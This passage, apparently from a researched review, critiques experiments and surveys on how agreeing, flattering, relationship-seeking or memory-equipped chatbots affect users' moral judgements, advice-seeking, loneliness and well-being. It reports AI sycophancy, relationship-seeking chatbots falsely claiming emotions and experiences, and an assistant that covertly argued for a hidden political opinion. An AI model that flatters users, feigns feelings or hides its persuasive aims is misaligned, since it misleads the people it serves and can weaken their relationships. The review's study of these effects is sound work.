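The shifts could be partly due to regression to the mean. People's ratings vary even when nothing has changed their mind. Someone who would usually give the teacher a 6 might give an 8 on a day when they are irritable. If researchers pick out the high ratings, many will be high by chance, and those will tend to be lower next time. Low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot was pushing ratings in these same directions.

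The comparison with the other four acts doesn't remove the problem. Their average of about 5.5 combines high and low ratings, so it would barely move if the high ones fell and the low ones rose. The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. It counts any movement in the chatbot's direction, up or down, as persuasion for the acts people discussed, but for the other acts it counts only upward movement as positive, so drift towards the middle mostly cancels out.

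Teng and colleagues anticipated this objection and split the undiscussed acts into those first rated above 5 and those rated below it. Straight after the conversation, ratings had not changed significantly for either group, but they had for the discussed acts. This is decent evidence that something in the conversations changed people's ratings, although for leniency the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

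This doesn't quite show that the chatbot's arguments caused the change. A participant who has talked about cats and dogs for five minutes can easily remember giving the teacher an 8 and give an 8 again. Someone who has just discussed the teacher may instead think about the question afresh, and their second rating may then differ by chance. A chatbot that discussed the act without trying to change the rating would control for this. Better still, the researchers could have chosen the direction of the argument at random, so that the chatbot sometimes argued for making a high rating even higher.

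The evidence that the shifts last is weaker. After two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts had also fallen significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. They argue that the persuasion survived because ratings of the discussed acts didn't change between the second and third measurements. But ratings of the undiscussed acts fell during that time, narrowing the difference in how far the two sets had moved. Because the comparison starts from the second measurement, it doesn't show whether the discussed acts had still moved further from their first ratings by the end.

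Teng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which people's conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days, and suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people. They also describe the effect as growing stronger, but the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those taken immediately after the conversation, and regression could explain some of the apparent persistence.

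The small sample is another weakness. Only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness, because many participants had no low ratings to raise. Teng and colleagues report Cohen's *d* of 1.58 for strictness straight after the conversation. Dividing the change by the ordinary spread of ratings gives about 0.95, and about 0.6 for leniency in the group of 47. These effects are still large for a five-minute conversation. The experiment is well worth repeating with several hundred people and directions chosen at random.

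### People who move away from the AI

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) shows that many people do not change their views in the direction a chatbot pushes them, although people mostly did in the experiments described so far. In the study, 304 Americans judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 that excluded the exact middle. They then read a single AI reply and could move the slider again. The replies varied in how detailed they were and how confident they sounded.

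Suppose a participant rates their agreement with an opinion at 70 and the AI argues against it. The researchers call a move to 60 weakening and a move to 40 a flip. If the AI had supported the opinion, a move to 80 would be reinforcement. They call a move away from the AI's position deviation, such as a rise to 80 after the AI argues against the opinion.

Deviation was surprisingly common. Often people had misunderstood which side the AI was on, rather than defied it. The researchers knew this because they had asked participants to state the AI's position. Deviation was also more likely when the AI sounded unsure, perhaps because people trusted it less.

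Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident replies also moved people's sliders but were less likely to make them change sides. This suggests that an assistant that disagrees with Dana should give specific reasons and make clear that they count against her view. A hint so gentle that she takes it as support could leave her surer than before. However, the replies in the experiment were single messages about matters such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, and she would presumably react differently to criticism of her own behaviour.

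In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them by appealing to one political side's values. The chatbots changed attitudes overall. But when the researchers read the conversations, people with moderate views seemed easier to convince, and some with more extreme views appeared to become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them.

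This is tentative, because it comes from reading conversations rather than from a planned comparison. It is compatible with Rathje and colleagues' finding that disagreement made attitudes less extreme on average, since the average can fall even if some people became more extreme. If it holds, disagreement would work worst for the people with the most extreme views, which would weaken the case for using it as the cure for sycophancy.

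### From one judgement to a person's values

The outcomes in these experiments are less fundamental than some of the papers' titles suggest. Rathje and colleagues measured opinions on policies and people's views of themselves. Cheng and colleagues measured people's judgment of one dispute and their intention to repair it. Even when chatbots appealed to political values, the aim was to change attitudes.

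Teng and colleagues measured judgements of particular acts, though they write of "moral values". If a lenient conversation about the manager who promotes a relative had made people care less about fairness, they should also have become more lenient towards another character in the study, a player who passes the ball only to close friends. Teng and colleagues tested whether ratings of the same act lasted, not whether the leniency extended to other acts.

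Their results on punishment also suggest a fairly shallow change. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people rated acts as less immoral but did not significantly reduce the punishment they wanted. When it argued for strictness, they wanted significantly more punishment only at the two-week follow-up. The researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality and that punishment is a separate judgement, but a person whose principles had changed would probably apply them to both immorality and punishment.

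Experiments like these could easily add a general values questionnaire, given before the conversation and again some weeks later. The most likely result is no detectable change, since values are fairly stable and one conversation about one quarrel gives people little reason to change them. Repeated conversations are more likely to have an effect. If each one leaves Dana slightly surer that Priya was at fault and slightly less inclined to apologise, she may behave differently, lose the friendship and only then decide that loyalty matters less than she used to think. Observing this would take longer than the three-week trial in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which looked at how people approach their closest relationships.

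## Randomised trials lasting days or weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues studied what happens when people take personal problems to an agreeing AI for weeks while still having friends and family to talk to. Those friends might correct the AI's mistakes, or the AI might change what users expect of their friends. Between January and April 2026, the researchers ran five studies with 3,075 people. In the largest, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI for three weeks.

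The neutral AI makes these studies especially useful, because the experiments with Mike and those by Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with disagreement.

### One model, three sets of instructions

All three AIs ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with identical instructions about tone and conversational style. The agreeing AI's instructions were to agree with the user's views and support them.

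For the neutral AI, the model first answered with no instructions about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any validating or affirming language. The challenging AI had the same instructions, plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

Given Dana's story, the agreeing AI would support her message to Priya, and the neutral AI would suggest several explanations for the cancellations. The challenging AI might ask why she sent the message before finding out what had happened.

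The neutral AI makes it hard to separate the effects of kindness from those of agreement. "That must have hurt" and "you were right to say so" both count as validating or affirming language, so the second step presumably removed both. A difference between the agreeing and neutral groups could therefore come from the AI agreeing with people, accepting their feelings, or both.

### Support that people expect from friends

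The first three studies took one session each. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64) much more from a person than from an AI, but had no clear preference about where practical information came from.

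In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the agreeing or the neutral AI. The agreeing AI scored higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), the things people had said they would rather get from a friend. It scored no higher for information.

In the third study, 592 people named the friend, relative or partner they would normally consult, talked to one of the AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the agreeing AI expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about the matter enough (*d* = 0.26). The study did not measure whether people went on to have the conversation. But if Dana feels she has talked about the matter enough, she has less reason to call the mutual friend who might tell her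 Priya's side.

### Three weeks of advice

In the three-week trial, participants assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The AIs kept no memory from one conversation to the next. The researchers built the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support for such decisions could do harm. The trial therefore probably shows larger effects than 12 conversations about ordinary matters would.

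Each week participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from people close to them. They favoured people, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale in the agreeing group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. By the end, the agreeing group were almost as inclined to ask their AI as their friends and family.

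People in the agreeing group were also a little less satisfied with their real-world social contact, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). The researchers registered this measure in advance but classed it as exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than a main outcome. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agreeing AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. Data from the group without AI could have helped to settle this, but that group filled in only the first and last surveys, while the others also answered questions every week.

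Ibrahim and colleagues think AI companions make being understood seem easy, so ordinary conversation compares badly. Their data fit this fairly well. People given a neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, while those given an agreeing AI felt only 0.13 points more. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. But the researchers randomised which AI people got, not how understood they felt, so someone having a bad month with friends might have reported both a narrow gap and low satisfaction.

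The effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI. This suggests that isolated people are not the only ones who respond to an agreeing AI in this way.

### What three weeks did not change

The agreeing group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt just as understood by them. The two groups also scored nearly the same on intellectual humility, the readiness to admit you may be wrong (*d* = 0.01). The agreeing group rated themselves slightly higher than the neutral group did, both relative to the average person (*d* = 0.06) and relative to particular people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to make an effect of 0.2 on humility or self-rating unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of 0.1.

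These results are milder than those of the single-conversation experiments. Rathje and colleagues' participants rated themselves further above average after one chat about politics with an AI that agreed with them, but such an increase may wear off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's persuasive effects had shrunk to about 14% of their original size at follow-up, and that an effect on charitable giving was undetectable four and a half months later. However, Teng and colleagues reported shifts in moral judgements that lasted two weeks, though regression to the mean could explain part of this result.

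Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether social satisfaction fell because discussing quarrels with an agreeing AI made people think worse of everyone involved. In an additional study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either the agreeing or the neutral AI. Those who used the agreeing AI did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants whose chatbot affirmed them felt clearly more in the right than participants whose chatbot disapproved. The two results are compatible if much of that difference came from the disapproval. Ratings from the three-week trial are consistent with this explanation. People with the agreeing AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Tappin (2026) argues more generally in *Are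 AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the harm a study finds depends on what the agreeing chatbot replaces, and that for most people the alternative is probably not an AI instructed to condemn them.

Dana's assistant may therefore harden her view of Priya less than the earlier experiments suggested. It would still not soften her view, and a neutral assistant might not either.

Some caution is warranted because blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling in the right, and a study of one conversation can't show the effect of a dozen. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so both groups in the blame study may have felt supported. Rathje and colleagues did find an effect of agreement in politics, where a chatbot can offer facts.

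### How the challenging AI fared

People who talked with the challenging AI enjoyed it less than people who talked with the agreeing AI. Session after session, they felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful, felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were also less certain of their own views, which could be good or bad depending on whether those views were right.

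The three AIs did not differ in their effects on participants' emotional well-being, so 12 sessions with the challenging AI seem to have done no emotional harm. About 16% of participants with an AI failed to finish all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups. However, everyone who finished got a $10 bonus, and people at home have no such incentive to keep using an assistant that irritates them.

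The researchers also analysed the content of the advice and found that the agreeing AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than advice from either of the others.

For advice-seeking and social satisfaction, Ibrahim and colleagues focus on the comparison with the neutral AI. It would be interesting to know whether three weeks of being challenged by an AI made participants see their friends more favourably, since people who have had to defend themselves to an AI might welcome sympathy from someone close to them more than usual.

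### Which AI people chose

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, in random order and without labels, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The agreeing AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. The rest split fairly evenly between the neutral and challenging AIs, judging by the test statistic in the article.

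People who chose the agreeing AI tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a menu of personalities is unlikely to protect users, since a majority will pick the one that agrees with them. That is probably right if the menu doesn't explain the options. But these participants didn't know how the three AIs differed, and a label such as "usually takes your side" might have changed some of their choices. The conversations also lasted only three turns each, and people may judge an AI listener differently after a month.

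### A relationship-seeking AI, in five doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how such judgements develop. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the AI sought a relationship with the user more than others. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses emotion, talks about itself, claims experiences it has not had and shows an interest in the user as a friend might.

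The researchers controlled this behaviour from inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. Using about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, the researchers trained another list of numbers, *v*, called a steering vector. Adding *v* at one layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely:

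steered numbers = original numbers + λ × *v*.

The dose, λ, was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the AI was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at 1 it was effusive. In a separate test, 297 people perceived the steps as roughly even. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 would be at about 0.28.

The researchers also simulated users who asked the AI to act more like a friend or more like a tool. The steered model barely changed from its assigned manner, whereas models given written instructions changed easily.

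But as the model became warmer, it also agreed with users more. Its sycophancy score on a standard test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The trial therefore measured the combined effects of friendliness and flattery, which many companion products offer together anyway.

### Liking it less and missing it more

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking AIs 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people found the relationship-seeking AIs less engaging over time and partly because they found the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They did not find the relationship-seeking AIs more helpful at any stage. People liked a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 most, and the full dose put some of them off.

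These ratings suggest that when companies train assistants by having raters compare replies from a single conversation, the raters will overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendly AI later. The ratings are a less clear warning about the 54.6% who chose the agreeing AI, because people in Ibrahim and colleagues' own trial felt increasingly understood by that AI as the weeks went on.

Attachment developed differently from liking. Each week Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking AIs. It rose in every group over the month, but faster with those AIs. People who had talked to them also became about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

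Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, so some of what looks like growing attachment may be ordinary sadness at saying goodbye. At the end, the researchers offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time and was unpaid, and 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two groups.

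About 23% of participants came to like their AI less while missing it more, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of possible dependence. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 11 who discuss emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI instead of politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate counts even slight changes in how much people liked and missed the AI, so it does not show how many people become addicted.

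Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on well-being. The effect on emotional health, which combined mood, anxiety and depression, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04, which was not statistically significant. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the friendlier AIs, but that benefit shrank over the month.

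People who discussed feelings and personal problems ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who debated British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But those who discussed feelings and problems did not seem worse off than people who had talked to the AI once, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

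### Did anyone's political views change?

Half of the participants debated policy questions with an AI that always argued in favour of the proposal, and rated their support before and after each conversation. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas each week in a task designed to measure persuasion. Kirk and colleagues have reserved the results on influence for a separate paper, and do not report in this article whether anyone's political or moral views changed. Even a large shift would be evidence about persuasion rather than about the effects of an AI agreeing with its user, because the AI took the same side whatever the participant thought.

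The article does report a change in beliefs about AI. After a month with a relationship-seeking AI, people rated it about 5 points more likely, out of 100, that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, though most still thought they weren't conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. This is some of the best evidence that regular conversation can change a belief, but the belief is about the listener, and an AI that claims emotions and experiences testifies to this directly, if falsely. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Dana would change her mind about loyalty.

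A longer trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), measured political opinions directly. Researchers gave some participants an assistant that covertly argued for one side on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The assistant had little effect on their views, but it argued its side in only 1.2 conversations per person on average, and 56% of the group never had such a conversation. An assistant with a hidden opinion may therefore get few chances to express it. Users who raise the same grievance every night would hear their AI's view of it far more often.

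### An AI that remembers

Memory might strengthen these effects, since a listener that recalls last week's conversation seems more like a friend. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tailored to you* with 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and no information about the participants in a third.

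Participants felt closer to the AI each day and rated it more competent and more useful, but these changes were about the same in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues had also given half of their participants an AI with a memory. These participants noticed the memory, but it did not make them like the AI more and had no effect on their well-being.

Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster in the memory group, although those participants did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate. The overall difference was small (3.3 details compared with 3.0 in the group without personalisation) and not quite statistically significant.

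The researchers also report that people in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice. After five days, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. This would fit Ibrahim and colleagues' findings, but it is weaker evidence. No group went without AI, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed anyway. The question about AI also changed during the study, from asking about chatbots in general to asking about the one participants had been using all week.

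Participants who used the questionnaire-based AI remained more comfortable consulting experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI with a file on the user feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. Their explanation is based on only one clear difference among a great many comparisons.

These small effects don't show that memory is harmless. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving models a stored profile of the user tended to make them agree more, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues had instructed their AI to offer new perspectives. They had also told it not to heighten the emotions in a conversation, after it sometimes did so in a pilot study. A commercial companion with a memory and no such instructions could behave quite differently.

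The questionnaire included a short version of Schwartz's value survey and a set of questions on moral principles, and the researchers used the answers to build the profiles. They did not ask the questions again at the end, so the trial could not measure whether participants' values changed. Five days would probably have been too short for a change, but the same design run over several months, with the questions repeated at the end, would come close to the study this field lacks.

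### Heavy users

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a text version, one with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

The assigned conditions made very little difference. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose their topics, but both differences were only three or four hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Even these small effects are doubtful because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, and having a voice led people to spend more time with it. Adjusting for something the treatment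 changed can create a difference or hide one.

Time spent with the chatbot was associated with larger differences. People who used it more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk, so this result, which news reports often treat as the main finding, can't show that heavier use caused the differences, just as a survey couldn't.

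*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show what four weeks without one would have done.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

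People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the other group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their general well-being and emotional state did not change significantly, and they worked about as many hours as before. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as a recipe.

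Very few of these people were using AI as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The most likely explanation is that AI had replaced small requests for help from other people, and the chat that goes with them. An assistant could have this effect without flattering anyone, so stricter limits on validation would not remove it.

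Zhao and colleagues' trial also casts some doubt on the usual reading of Fang and colleagues' results, that more time with a chatbot makes people lonelier. If it did, the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping, but daily use made no difference to the benefit. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people.

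Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had just given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. The researchers asked the comparison group to abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem, but one day is a much smaller sacrifice than 14. The two-week group also earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the others, which may be why more of them completed the last survey (86% compared with 74%). The results were similar after correcting for the uneven dropout.

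The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations, although both groups could use AI again by then. The two-week group said they were using it less, but among participants who shared their records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. If the two-week group had largely gone back to their old habits, the most likely explanation for their still being less lonely is that they had kept up with the people they had started talking to.

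### What the trials measured

None of the five main trials repeated a questionnaire about values. Longer studies, such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which questioned Character.AI users twice about a year apart, did not assign participants at random. The table lists what each trial compared and how close it came to measuring a change in what people believe or value.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Main outcomes | Beliefs, attitudes or values |
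|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Agreeing, neutral, challenging or no AI | Advice-seeking, social satisfaction, humility, self-rating | Certainty about one's own views; no values |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Five doses of relationship-seeking; emotional or political topics; memory or none | Liking, attachment, well-being | Beliefs about AI consciousness; policy support measured but not reported |
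| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | AI with a memory, a user profile or neither | Closeness, disclosure, comfort asking for advice | Values at the start only |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | Loneliness, social contact, dependence | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Loneliness, social contact, well-being | None |
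| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | 8 weeks | Covert persuasion over eight weeks, a single attempt or none | Opinion on universal basic income | A political attitude |

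## Studies that follow companion users for a year or more

The longest of those trials lasted eight weeks, but many people use AI companions for years. To study use over such long periods, researchers mostly observe people who chose their own companions, so they lose the protection of random assignment.

Suppose Dana and Priya stop speaking in March, and by April Dana is lonely and talks to an assistant every night. In a May survey, she is recorded as a heavy user and rates her loneliness at 5 out of 7, while people who don't use AI this way average 3. Her loneliness came first, but someone who saw only the survey could blame the assistant for it. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. The assistant might even be helping. Dana might have scored 6 without it, and the survey wouldn't show that.

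### Companionship and disclosure in a single survey

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026. Half of the participants had used the service for over a year, but they answered only one survey. Its well-being score combined life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

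Only 11.8% of participants, about 133 people, said they used chatbots mainly for companionship, yet 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The companionship group scored 0.48 lower on well-being (apparently in points on a seven-point scale) than people who used chatbots as intensively for other purposes. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to be in the companionship group.

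Among people who used chatbots for companionship, each standard deviation increase in willingness to confide in them was associated with well-being about 0.30 points lower, while among people who used them for other purposes it was associated with slightly higher well-being, by 0.08 points. The lower well-being is surprising if confiding in a chatbot brings relief, as confiding in people often does. Reverse causation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is possible, explains the pattern at least as well as harm from the chatbot does. The most revealing conversations were largely about emotional distress (60.8%), suicidal thoughts (18.0%) and substance use (17.5%), and someone with suicidal thoughts already has low well-being and more to disclose. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from participants' own descriptions instead of their stated purpose.

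More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. This may partly reflect how intensity was measured. The scale includes pride in using chatbots as well as time spent on them, and contented people may be more likely to say they are proud of something.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a possible vicious circle and links intense use among people with small social networks to poor well-being. In the paper's figures, however, more intense use in general was associated with higher well-being. Each standard deviation of intensity went with 0.25 points more well-being for someone with an average number of confidants, 0.36 for someone with few (one standard deviation below average) and 0.14 for someone with many. People with few confidants were less happy overall, but the heavy users among them were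 happier than the light users.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same numbers as a hint that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of friendship. The numbers could equally mean that chatbots help people with few friends the most. The researchers found no sign that using chatbots for companionship made up for having few confidants.

### Who donated their chats

For a $20 bonus, 237 participants installed a browser extension and donated 4,664 conversations, averaging about 100 messages each. They could choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the conversations and romantic role-play in 68.0%.

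The 80.3% probably overstates how often users discussed their own troubles. In one "support" conversation summarised in the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the user wants help to "carry on their legacy" and manage a role in an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy character's problem than the user's own.

Compared with other participants, donors were also more willing to confide in chatbots, had used them for longer, were more often single and had lower well-being. The supplement describes them as more intensive users, but its analysis shows that they were less intensive. The logs therefore over-represent open and relatively unhappy people and under-represent the heaviest users.

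The researchers adjusted for who donated logs, but only by age, gender, relationship status and length of use. They left out willingness to disclose, intensity and well-being, all of which clearly predicted donation. After this adjustment, people with a larger share of companionship conversations had lower well-being, as in the survey. Donors gave their logs and well-being scores at about the same time, so the logs also don't show whether the companionship conversations or the lower well-being came first.

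### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) repeatedly surveyed the same group of adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people completed at least one of the four surveys and 979 completed all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had recently used a chatbot socially, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

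Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

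In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains the difference by saying that the broader measure captures something closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is plausible, but the evidence that chatbots increase loneliness still comes from one question, whereas both measures support the reverse effect, that loneliness increases chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

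The time order doesn't rule out a third cause. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house or a break-up, but not about friendships that slowly cool. If Dana and Priya drifted apart over eight months, that might lead Dana to use a chatbot more in the spring and also to feel more isolated by the summer.

### Character.AI users a year later

Folk and Dunn surveyed the general public, most of whom didn't use chatbots socially. *Living with AI Companions* comes from the same group as the *Nature Human Behaviour* paper and follows people who were already using Character.AI. The researchers surveyed 1,182 of them, and 439 again after an average of 12 months. They measured engagement in three ways:

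- **Interaction intensity** combined daily time, the number of chatbots the person could confide in, and statements about routine and attachment, such as being sorry if the chatbots disappeared.
- **Companionship use** came from people's stated purposes and, separately, from the words they chose to describe their chatbots.
- **Self-disclosure** came from three statements about how easy it was to be open with a chatbot. It measured willingness to share rather than what people had actually shared.

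All three persisted. By the second survey, 108 people had stopped using the chatbots, and the researchers counted their engagement as zero. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later.

The researchers conclude that the different kinds of engagement reinforce one another, though the evidence for part of that conclusion is weak. People who named companionship as their main purpose later used chatbots more intensively, but people who merely described their chatbots as companions did not.

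The table shows the links with well-being in standard deviations, after adjusting for well-being at the start. The companionship row uses people's descriptions.

| Measure | Early use to later use | Early use to later well-being, directly | Early use to later well-being, through later use | Later use to later well-being, through time with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
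| Companionship use | 0.28 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.02 |

An indirect link is the product of the links that make it up. For intensity,

0.42 (early use to later use) × −0.08 (later use to later well-being) ≈ −0.03.

A person one standard deviation above average in early intensity of use would, through continued use, be about a thirtieth of a standard deviation lower in well-being a year later. There was a similar link through time with people, since heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These associations are very small, and for companionship as a stated purpose, the link through later use was not statistically significant.

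### What the year-long design can and can't establish

The researchers found no direct link between companion use at the start and a later fall in well-being, which would have been the most convincing evidence that use gradually lowers well-being. Early use could still be harmful if its whole effect came through continued use, but the case for harm then depends on the indirect links.

Those links depend on a single survey in which participants reported their later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier accounts for people who were already unhappy then, but not for people who became unhappy during the year. Someone who grew depressed in the tenth month might stop seeing friends and talk to a chatbot instead, and her answers would still fit the researchers' account.

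The researchers tried to address this by simulating each person's use between the surveys as a blend of their two answers. Simulated use was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as the blend gave more weight to the earlier answer. This may be because recent use matters more, but the same pattern would appear if people's current mood were driving their current use. The blend also adds no information about what happened between the surveys.

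The two-week abstention trial gives some independent support to the idea that AI displaces human company, although few of its participants used AI as a companion.

Drop-out is another problem, because 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, which probably would not bias the results by itself. But those who returned had been less happy and less intensive users at the start, so a simple comparison of the two surveys is misleading. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only those who returned.

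Drop-out can bias the links in either direction. If people whose lives had improved stopped using both Character.AI and Prolific, the remaining sample would make companions look worse than they are. If the people who became most isolated stopped answering surveys, the sample would make companions look better. The researchers used a statistical correction based on how people who returned differed at the start from those who didn't, but no correction can show what happened to the dropouts during the year.

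The study also had no comparison group of people who never used a companion. About half of the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year when the study began, so any early effect on them would have ended before the first survey.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, avoided both problems by using old Reddit posts. They identified people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They compared 1,984 of these people with others who had posted in similar ways beforehand and who came from forums about general chatbots, voice assistants, and films and cute animals.

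Their main method is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among Replika users − change in the comparison group.

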